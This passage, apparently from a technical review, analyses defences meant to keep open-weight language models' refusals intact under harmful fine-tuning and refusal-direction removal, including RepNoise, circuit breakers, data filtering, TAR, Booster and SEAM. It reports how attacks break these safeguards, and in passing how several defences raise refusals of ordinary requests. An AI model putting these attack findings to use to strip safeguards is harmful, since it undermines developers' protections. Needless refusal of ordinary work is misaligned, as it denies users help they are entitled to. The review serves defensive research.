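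They first compared each defended model's weights with those of a harmfully fine-tuned Llama 2. Training without the noise term produced its largest differences in the last few layers, while RepNoise spread them more evenly. They acknowledge that it isn't clear what such differences mean, so they also repeated the defence with some layers frozen so that training could not change them. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31. The figures are harmfulness scores after an attack.

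| Frozen layers | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 1,000 examples, middle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

RepNoise clearly needs to change the early layers, because it gave no protection when it couldn't. But freezing the last twelve layers (20 to 31) made almost no difference, so the defence doesn't depend on changes throughout the model. It is hard to believe that freezing only the last layer broke the defence against the larger attack when freezing all twelve did not. Each row of the table seems to reflect a single training run, and the method's results vary widely between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

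Rosati and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to harmful text at each layer. RepNoise lowered this probability fairly evenly across layers, whereas training without noise lowered it mostly in the later layers. However, the RepNoise loss penalises harmful predictions at every layer, so this result mainly confirms that training achieved its objective.

Rosati and colleagues ran a more independent test by training probes on each layer's average hidden state. The probes were significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original, but that RepNoise model was an earlier version with a different weight on one loss term. (Which term is unclear, because the paper's main text and its algorithm attach the symbol to different ones.) On the version used in the main experiment, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.3 percentage points, which was not statistically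 significant. In the search for good settings, the earlier version's weight gave a harmfulness score of 0.65 after the strongest main attack, compared with 0.12 for the final one. The setting that removed more of the information the probes could detect therefore apparently gave less protection, though the two versions may have differed in other ways as well.

The probe may not measure whether the model knows how to write harmful text, because a model can detect that a text is harmful without that knowledge, and it needs to detect harm to refuse. After RepNoise, the last layer's states for harmful and harmless text were still separate when plotted along their two main directions of variation. The harmful states had become much more tightly bunched, which is evidence that the training changed their structure but doesn't measure the knowledge they contain.

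### Where RepNoise failed

Rosati and colleagues report in an appendix that attacks with a higher learning rate than those in the main experiment brought harmfulness back to 0.74. The defence was also extremely sensitive to how it was trained. Doubling the defence's learning rate or training it for twice as long left harmfulness at 0.74 or more after the strongest main attack. Changing the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training examples, had a similar effect. The seed used for the main results gave 0.11 in this comparison and the two others gave 0.75 and 0.77, although the researchers describe one of those two as resistant in the paper's text. They say they didn't choose the seed for its results, and they list the sensitivity among the method's limitations.

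A developer could deal with that by trying several seeds and releasing the best model. A change in the attacker's data is a harder problem. The defended model's harmfulness was 0.06 when the attack used 100 examples from BeaverTails, but 0.74 when it used 100 from HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions. Further defence training on other HEx-PHI questions reduced this to 0.01, so the method can cover the new data once the developer has some of it. Models defended with BeaverTails were also easy to retrain to produce toxic text. After the mildest version of that attack, they scored 0.63, worse than the undefended model's 0.40.

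These failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that RepNoise removes harmful information. A hundred new examples can't contain much of what a model would need to know about fraud, violence and other harms, so the model presumably still had that knowledge. Tests on Llama 2 7B without safety training also suggest that the information remained. RepNoise reduced the model's harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate brought it back to 0.63. If RepNoise had removed the information, earlier safety training shouldn't have mattered. RepNoise seems instead to make a particular range of harmful text hard to relearn for an attacker whose data resemble the developer's. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey with its own tests, found that defences designed for one phase of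 fine-tuning rarely generalise to attacks from another.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also train on the hidden states of harmful text, but they defend against an attacker who tries to get a harmful answer from the model without changing its weights, through prompts, prefilling or direct interference with the states. They argue that a developer can't anticipate every attack, but that all successful attacks must lead the model through states that produce harmful output, so training should disrupt those states.

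Their main method, representation rerouting, keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. For a harmful text, let $h_{\text{old}}$ be the original model's state and $h_{\text{new}}$ the state in the model under training. The rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

and for harmless text a second loss keeps the states where they were:

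$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

The rerouting loss reaches zero once the new state is perpendicular to the old one, and the maximum keeps the loss from falling further if the state turns past that point. During training, the weight on this loss halves while the weight on the retain loss grows from zero to match it. Training changes only small add-on matrices called low-rank adapters. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful states towards a fixed random direction, which is closer to RepNoise, but that training failed to converge.

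In a model that already refuses, a harmful request would normally set off a refusal, and the training would then reroute the refusal's states. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone, which resemble what the model would process after an attack had got past its refusals. To preserve ordinary refusals, they added examples of them to the harmless set. A circuit-broken model has its old refusals plus a separate mechanism that takes over if they fail. The loss doesn't train the model to refuse at that point, so the answer may become incoherent.

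On Llama 3 8B, attack success rates fell from 84.9% to 3.3% for prefilling, from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG, and from 91.2% to 8.7% for an attack that shifts the hidden states along refusal-related directions. The last attack is the closest to direction removal, and the method probably helps against it because the rerouting doesn't depend on the refusal direction. The MT-Bench score for conversational ability barely changed (8.05 to 8.00), but refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) soon cast doubt on the robustness figures by reaching 100% success with a modified attack on the input embeddings.

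Zou and colleagues got much of the benefit of circuit breakers from a simpler safeguard, a small classifier that reads the original model's hidden states and stops the answer when it detects harm. Over five test conditions on Llama 3, average attack success was 32.6% for the original model, 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. However, the attackers didn't know about the classifier, and anyone running their own copy of the model could leave it out, whereas circuit breakers are part of the weights.

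The evidence on what circuit breakers do to the hidden states is thin. Zou and colleagues compared the original and modified versions of Llama 3 on a harmful answer whose opening they had written for the model. The states matched at layer 5, but from layer 10 onwards their directions diverged sharply, and their lengths often grew a great deal even though the loss doesn't control length. The change began about where one would expect, since the training had acted on layers 10 and 20. A few other prompts on a Mistral model gave similar results, though the divergence sometimes started only after the model had begun to write. These results don't indicate that the safeguard is redundant or spread over many layers.

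Rerouting a hidden state also need not destroy the information in it. Suppose training sends every harmful state $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. A state of (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), which is perpendicular to the original, so the rerouting loss is zero. But every harmful state has been rotated by the same 90 degrees, so fine-tuning could restore the old behaviour by teaching later layers to reverse the rotation. Real training is unlikely to produce such a simple mapping, but later results suggest that the knowledge does survive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied circuit breakers to their own models and found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly made the circuit breakers ineffective.

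### Keeping the knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that methods applied after pretraining struggle to remove knowledge deeply. They tried instead to stop the model from acquiring it, by filtering out text related to biological threats and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions that serve as a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

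Their filter has two stages. A blocklist search passes any document containing fewer than two listed terms, which clears over 90% of documents with very little computation. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then decides whether to keep the rest. The full pipeline used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, about 8.4% of those in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that concentrates on high-quality text. The weaker version uses the classifier only in the final phase and removes about 5% of the documents there.

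A model that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline.

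The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times what circuit breakers withstood, with or without latent adversarial training. Attackers could consistently undo earlier tamper-resistance methods within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues count RepNoise among those methods. Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, which is consistent with the models never having learned it.

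They concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that building the benchmark and its datasets cost more than $200,000. This is plausible for specialised biology, but it would give little protection where the relevant text is easy to collect. The models were also weak for their size and had no instruction training, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to a capable chat model. A developer also has to filter before pretraining, so the method can't be used on a model that already exists.

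Replacing the knowledge with falsehoods worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing deliberately incorrect biology to the final phase of training but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it taught them enough about the subject to guess better.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. However, no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage with the questions.

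Filtering training data also seems to remove harmful knowledge but not the willingness to behave harmfully. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove, while a tendency to comply or to be abusive requires no particular facts and can emerge from almost any training data. If so, a developer who wants a model to decline requests for threats or insults still has to train it to refuse them.

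## Training against simulated fine-tuning

Developers can try to make trained refusals withstand harmful fine-tuning by simulating such attacks during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did this with TAR, the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how safe the copy still is, and adjusts the original weights so that later copies stay safer after such fine-tuning.

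The threat model assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them in any way, but only within a limited budget, such as 500 training steps. Someone with enough compute to repeat a large share of the original pretraining would not need the released model. The threat model excludes prompt attacks. The developer must also preserve the model's ordinary abilities, since otherwise they could resist every attack by overwriting the weights with random numbers.

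Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on two tasks with Llama 3 8B. The first, knowledge restriction, requires the model to be unable to answer expert-level questions about biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity. They measured this with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on subjects close to dangerous knowledge. In the second, the refusal task, the model may keep its knowledge but should decline harmful requests.

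### The inner and outer loops

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For refusal, this is Meta's own safety training. For knowledge restriction, Tamirisa and colleagues first trained the model to move its hidden states on restricted text towards random vectors, with a fixed vector for each token. A fixed vector still identifies its token, so the objection to RepNoise's random-looking states applies here too. With this safeguard alone, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks recovered most of the knowledge and raised accuracy to 61.6%.

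The main training then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, usually on harmful text. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along the way, measure the copy's safety on harmful text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Work out which change to the weights would improve those measurements, add a term that preserves ordinary ability, and update the original model. This is the outer loop.
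4. Discard the copy.

In symbols, TAR minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, and the two $\lambda$ values set the balance. The second term is

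$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

On ordinary text $x$, the first part measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and the second keeps the model's hidden states close to those of the starting model $\theta_0$.

Using the intermediate copies saves computation because each is the result of a shorter attack, so a single 64-step run supplies attacks of many lengths. Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions with inner loops of 8, 16 and 32 steps. In a 1,000-step test, protection lasted longer in the versions trained with longer inner loops.

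The outer loop needs to know how changing the original weights would affect the attacked copy. Write the attacked weights as $\theta' = \theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the total change made by the attack. Moving $\theta$ would also alter $\Delta$, because the attack would start elsewhere and follow a different path. Tracing that effect through 64 steps of an eight-billion-parameter model is impractical, so TAR treats $\Delta$ as a constant:

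$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx \nabla_{\theta'}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

Suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta = 2$, and a harmful loss of $\theta^2/2$, whose slope at any point equals $\theta$. An attack step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.8. The developer wants to adjust the original weight so that the harmful loss is higher after the attack. The slope at the attacked weight is 1.8, but that weight moves by only 0.9 for every unit the original moves, so the true slope with respect to the original weight is 1.62. TAR would use 1.8. After 20 such steps, the true slope would be only 12% of TAR's estimate. With one weight, this error affects only the size of the update, but with billions it can also affect the direction.

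### Different losses for knowledge and refusal

An attacker who fine-tunes on restricted text lowers the model's cross-entropy on that text. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried the obvious defence of raising it, but this caused two problems. Training can diverge because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The loss is 6.9 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001, and 13.8 when the probability is 0.000001. The model also learned to keep its loss very high for the first few steps of an attack and low afterwards, which barely delays the attacker.

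For knowledge restriction, they therefore maximise entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy reaches its maximum when every token is equally likely, which is about 11.8 for Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in the inner loop. In one test with a 1,000-step attack, cross-entropy never fell below 7, although the training had simulated only 64 steps. A model trained with an earlier unlearning method lost its protection in fewer than 20 steps.

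Maximum entropy would be the wrong target for refusal, because a model that guesses every token at random produces gibberish. A refusing model has to understand the request and produce a particular kind of answer. TAR therefore uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for training on pairs of better and worse answers. Given a refusal $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$, it is

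$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_{\theta'}(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{P_{\theta'}(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from the model before TAR, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, suppose an attack raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 2 and leaves the refusal unchanged. The loss is then about 2.1. If the attacked copy also raised the refusal's log-probability by 3, the loss would be about 0.3.

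This objective requires less of the model than the entropy loss does, because it compares one refusal with one harmful answer. A model can favour the refusal in that pair while still giving most of its probability to other harmful answers.

### Results for restricted knowledge

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked each biosecurity model in 26 ways and each of the other models in 24. The attacks differed in their data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and in whether they changed all the weights or only small adapters. Most ran for 500 steps, and the researchers repeated each attack with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy in per cent. RMU is an earlier method that scrambles hidden states on restricted text, and "ordinary" refers to questions on unrelated subjects.

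| Subject | Defence | Ordinary, before attack | Restricted, before attack | Restricted, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
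| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

RMU lost nearly all its effect, while TAR kept average accuracy close to chance. TAR still failed in some cases because its protection varied against attacks through adapters and against learning rates outside the range used in training. An earlier version also failed against attacks that combined restricted and ordinary data in two phases. Adding a short attack of this kind to TAR's training reduced accuracy after the full-length versions from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch a known weakness, but TAR does not automatically protect against attacks unlike those simulated in training.

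The first published results for TAR were too favourable because a software fault limited the test attacks to data orders already used in TAR's training. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that robustness at 1,000 steps varied with the data order, and Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this. In their corrected results, shown in the table, protection was mostly consistent for 500 steps and erratic after that.

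TAR reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. On the biosecurity model, the initial safeguard accounted for 7.6 of the 12.6 points lost. A lower weight on the tamper-resistance loss would have kept ordinary accuracy at 62.5%, with restricted accuracy after attacks at 39.9%. TAR also takes a lot of computation. Training used eight large data-centre GPUs and ran 750 outer updates, each with a 64-step simulated attack, for a total of 48,000 attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation needed for larger models as a limitation.

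The attacks also damaged the defended models. Where accuracy on restricted questions stayed low after an attack, accuracy on ordinary questions was low too. In one version without the initial safeguard, fine-tuning on the restricted subjects lowered the restricted score from 47.3 to 35.5%. Some of TAR's resistance therefore comes from the model breaking under attack. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this because they consider keeping the stolen model useful to be the attacker's problem. But an honest user whose data include restricted material could ruin a model in the same way. Fine-tuning on clean data did not cause this damage. Training the biosecurity model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7% and its restricted score only from 28.1 to 30.1%.

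### Results for refusal

The gains for refusal were much smaller. The next table shows attack success on HarmBench before and after harmful fine-tuning, averaged over five attacks, for three versions of Llama 3 8B.

| Defence | MT-Bench score | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7 | 72.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 8.0 | 1.4 | 84.8 |
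| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4 | 63.9 |

TAR lowered attack success after fine-tuning by 8.6 points but more than doubled it before any fine-tuning. (The paper's text gives 61.7% instead of 63.9%.) A developer who worries about both prompts and fine-tuning would give up a good deal of protection against prompts for a small gain against fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues say that reducing attack success before fine-tuning was not their priority, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard such as circuit breakers.

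The poor result is surprising because TAR met its training objective almost perfectly. By the end of training, the attacked copies favoured the refusal in nearly every pair. The test attacks used different harmful data, which may explain part of the gap between training and test results. The loss may explain more of it, because a model can favour a refusal over one particular harmful answer and still not refuse.

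### Safety across a region of weight space

TAR is meant to keep the model safe across the weights that an attacker could reach from the released version. It samples only some of the paths that harmful fine-tuning might take through the model's eight-billion-dimensional weight space, and relies on similar paths being safe as well.

This kind of spread does not directly require any particular number of refusal directions. Training could enlarge the component along one direction, as LAT may do, so that harmful fine-tuning needs many more steps to shrink it. The model would then be highly resistant to fine-tuning but have no redundancy.

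Permanently removing a direction changes the weights, so the edited model is another point in weight space. But the edit doesn't come from training on harmful text, and the simulated attacks may never produce weights close to that point.

### Vaccine and Booster

Two related methods simulate less of the attack. Both address a narrower threat, in which a customer uploads partly harmful data to a company's fine-tuning service and the company does the training.

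In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned models on a mix of harmful and harmless data and measured how far this moved the hidden states for harmful prompts. The shift grew with the share of harmful data, and they suspected that it broke refusal. A small change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix changes its output for an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$, so a developer can imitate the effect of fine-tuning by adding a disturbance directly to the hidden states.

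Vaccine trains on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and never needs harmful answers. One pass through the model finds the gradient $g_l$ of the loss with respect to each layer's hidden states. A second pass adds the disturbance

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\sum_k \lVert g_k\rVert^2}}$$

at every layer $l$, and the model learns to give the safe answer anyway. The constant $\rho$ fixes the total size of the disturbance. If a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, they would receive disturbances of length $0.6\rho$ and $0.8\rho$. The method amounts to latent adversarial training with a one-step search, applied to a different threat. It lowered the share of harmful answers by up to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary refusal training. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) disturbs only selected layers, which saves the memory needed to store gradients and disturbances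 for all of them.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, do use harmful answers. Let $f$ be the loss on safe answers and $h$ the loss on harmful ones. Booster minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the amount by which one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning lowers the harmful loss. Booster trains the model to keep that drop small, whereas TAR trains it to be safe after the attack. Suppose one simulated step takes model A's harmful loss from 3 to 2 and model B's from 1.5 to 1.45. Booster's second term favours B, because its loss fell by only 0.05. A simplified TAR that trained for a high harmful loss after the attack would favour A, whose loss is still 2. When Huang and colleagues tried such a loss, training easily collapsed, leaving a model that repeated a single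 word. Like B, the Booster models in their tests started with a fairly low harmful loss, which then fell slowly.

The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on data of which a tenth was harmful.

| Fine-tuning examples | Refusal training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

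Booster clearly did better than Vaccine, but both became less effective as the customer supplied more data. Booster helped less when the customer's harmless examples were general instructions instead of a classification task, reducing harmful answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. Making the simulated step five times larger raised harmful answers from 8.3% to 72.4%. Booster needs three gradient computations for each update and took about three and a half times as long as ordinary refusal training, which is far less than a 64-step inner loop would require.

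### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, turned the damage that TAR causes as a side effect into the main goal. Their method, SEAM, leaves the attacker free to fine-tune the model but tries to make harmful training ruin its general ability. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM minimises

$$-\log \ell_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{refusal}} + \beta\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

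The last term trains the gradient of the attack's loss, $g_a$, and the gradient of the ordinary loss, $g_b$, to point in opposite directions. If $g_a = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-0.8, 0.6)$, their cosine similarity is −0.8. An attack step of size 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.1, 0), which raises the ordinary loss by about 0.08. Fine-tuning the model towards harmful answers therefore also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

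The first term makes harmful answers less likely at the start, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. The middle term, computed on refusals, keeps the model stable. Without it, the model's general ability fell almost to chance during the defence's own training.

Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives of the loss, which take too much compute for a large model. SEAM estimates their effect by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how much each gradient changes. Even with this estimate, the cosine term roughly tripled the training time.

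SEAM lowered Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The defended model also learned harmless tasks about as well as the original and refused fewer harmless prompts that look risky. It stayed safe and capable after weak harmful fine-tuning, but the strongest attack brought its accuracy below 30%, which is near chance on some of the tests. Without the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged general ability, so the collapse comes from the opposed gradients.

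Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harmfulness score exceeds 10% while general accuracy stays above 30%. By this measure, none of the attacks in their main comparison succeeded. In a separate test, the attacker used kinds of harm absent from SEAM's training, and one attack, the weakest, succeeded with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and accuracy of 49.7%. That harmfulness score was still well below the undefended model's 27.1%. Stronger attacks reduced harmfulness to zero as accuracy fell.

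The opposed gradients can't fully explain SEAM's protection. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest ordinary, harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% without SEAM, yet general accuracy stayed at 50.8%, so the model had not self-destructed. The other two terms may have provided most of the protection, or the ordinary examples may have repaired the damage as it occurred. If the examples did repair it, an attacker could include them deliberately. Wang and colleagues tested some attacks that also try to preserve ordinary ability and report that SEAM resisted them, but they leave more specialised attacks to future work.

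Several later methods also aim to make the model collapse. Wang and colleagues describe two of them. CTRAP (2025) simulates one harmful fine-tuning step and trains the resulting model to repeat a fixed token. SDD (2025) makes high-quality answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning. Token Buncher (2026) applies the same idea against attackers who use reinforcement learning.

### Removing a direction from TAR and SEAM models

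SEAM's trap depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient. Direction removal uses no gradient and no training, so it doesn't set off the trap. Kuo and colleagues tested direction removal on Llama 3.1 8B with requests from BeaverTails. It raised the rate of harmful responses from 13% to 85% without a defence, from 2% to 73% with SEAM, and from 5% to 26% with TAR.

As in the tests of ART, the attack counted as successful if any variant worked. With a single variant chosen in advance, the rate was still 58% for SEAM, but for TAR it was only 6%, about the same as with no attack. TAR therefore seems to have protected this model against an edit that TAR's training never simulated.

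That protection did not carry over well to another model. On Gemma 3 1B, direction removal succeeded 93% of the time without a defence, 80% with SEAM and 76% with TAR. Li and colleagues also found that a defence's effect depended on the model's architecture and its earlier safety training. The results also depend on the judge. In a second test of Llama 3.1 8B on BeaverTails, with a different judge, Kuo and colleagues recorded success rates of 99% without a defence, 98% with SEAM and 83% with TAR. TAR still did better than SEAM, but its advantage over no defence shrank from 59 points to 16.

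The second test also included fine-tuning on data that was one-tenth harmful, the kind of attack both methods were built to withstand. TAR lowered attack success from 76.6% to 50.4%, but SEAM lowered it only to 73.4%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, SEAM withstood a larger share of harmful data. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used BeaverTails for both the defence and the attack, while Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on a different dataset. RepNoise failed in a similar way when the attacker's data came from an unfamiliar source. The two groups also used different models and attacks, so the data may not explain all of the difference. TAR was not at full strength in Kuo and colleagues' tests, because they simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps to limit refusals of harmless requests.

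### Hidden states and lost helpfulness

To explain why TAR resisted direction removal better than SEAM, Kuo and colleagues compared hidden states from the undefended, SEAM and TAR models. They removed a refusal direction from each model, generated 128 tokens, and plotted the final token's hidden state in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart in the TAR model, closer in the SEAM model and closest in the undefended one, which matches the order of the attack results. The researchers suggest that a safeguard works better when the model can still distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

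The plots are weak evidence for that explanation. Kuo and colleagues compared them by eye and reported no measure of the separation. They also recorded the states after the model had written much of its answer. A refusal is worded very differently from a helpful reply, so a model that refuses more often would show more separation regardless of why it refuses. Even a clear separation would not show that refusal is redundant.

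TAR's resistance may also come partly from a loss of ability. Kuo and colleagues found that the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0% on MMLU, the SEAM version 63.0% and the TAR version 47.4%. The TAR model's answers to ordinary instructions were less like the reference answers, and it refused 2.4% of those instructions, compared with 0.1% for the original. The SEAM model refused about as many (2.6%) but otherwise followed instructions almost as well as the original. A 1-billion-parameter Llama trained with TAR refused 5.4%.

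Removing the direction made the TAR model worse at following ordinary instructions. Its score for similarity to the reference answers fell from 28.9 to 21.6, while the scores of the other two models rose. If the edit damaged its answers to harmful requests in the same way, some answers counted as safe may have been failed attempts to comply. Kuo and colleagues don't separate these from refusals, so we can't tell from their results how much of TAR's advantage comes from refusal.

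## Writing refusals that differ in length and wording

The defences described so far change how a model learns to refuse, but developers can also change the refusals it learns from, which tend to be very uniform. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 1.1 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". If nearly every refusal opens with the same few words, training pushes the model towards the same outputs on every harmful prompt. The internal change that produces those outputs may then be just as uniform, and easy to remove.

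### From first words to a refusal direction

Labunets set out this argument mathematically. A model scores each possible next token $k$ by comparing its final hidden state with an output vector $w_k$. Suppose a training refusal begins with token $r$. The gradient of the loss on that token, with respect to the final hidden state, is

$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives token $k$. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the state towards $w_r$ and away from the tokens the model was already predicting. If every refusal starts with the same token, the first term is the same for every prompt. The pushes then point in much the same direction, unless the second term varies a great deal.

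Stable rank, which measures roughly how many directions account for most of a matrix's size, makes the prediction precise. Suppose a matrix has one row per training refusal, with a 1 in the column for that refusal's first token and 0 elsewhere. Its stable rank is 1 divided by the fraction of refusals that use the most common opening. This is 1 if all the refusals begin with "I", and 8 if they use eight openings equally often. With sixteen openings, it is still only 2 if one of them starts half the refusals. Adding a few rare alternatives to a stock phrase should therefore help little.

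An idealised case shows why variety might help. Suppose each opening has its own output vector of length 1, perpendicular to the others, and training adds that vector to the state of the matching harmful prompts. With one opening, removing the difference in means erases the whole signal. With two, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which keep 71% of their length. With sixteen equally common openings, they keep 97%, though an attacker could still erase the whole signal by removing all sixteen vectors. Real output vectors also overlap, and later layers may not be able to use what remains.

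The formula applies to the last layer, but removal usually works best with a direction from the middle layers. To test whether the argument also holds in the middle layers, Labunets studied OLMo 2 1B, a 16-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each prompt, he took one tiny training step on the first token of an answer, measured how the hidden state moved, and then restored the weights. Steps towards a refusal moved the middle-layer states along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved them the other way. The movements were also about as concentrated as the model's existing refusal signal, with stable ranks of roughly 1 to 3 for both.

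The match was only partial. At layer 7, the main axis of the movements had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The experiment also started from a model that had already learned to refuse, so it shows that first-token training pushes along the existing direction, but not that such training created it.

In the institute's published checkpoints, Labunets found no working refusal direction in the base model but found one after supervised fine-tuning. Removing the direction did more damage in the later checkpoints, after preference training and reinforcement learning, even though stable rank had hardly changed. Something other than stable rank must also affect how vulnerable a model is.

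### Fine-tuning with varied openings

Labunets first compared groups of 80 harmful prompts on the unmodified model. The groups differed in how many different openings the dataset's refusals used. Groups with more openings had higher stable rank, and removing the direction increased harmful answers less. But the prompts also differed between groups, and the model's own refusals were much more uniform than the dataset's, so the variety of the prompts could explain the result.

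His controlled experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed. He took 40 harmless chemistry questions and paired them with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens in equal proportions. He fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each version and compared the copies at the first checkpoint where they refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more first tokens had a higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and removing the difference in means reduced their refusals less.

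Labunets also followed two of the copies through training. The largest drop at any point was 55 percentage points with eight openings and 37.5 with sixteen, so the attack became weaker but still worked. In both copies, the drop was largest soon after the model learned to refuse and then shrank with further training. Released chat models have had far more training yet remain vulnerable, so the simulation probably leaves out something important about real safety training.

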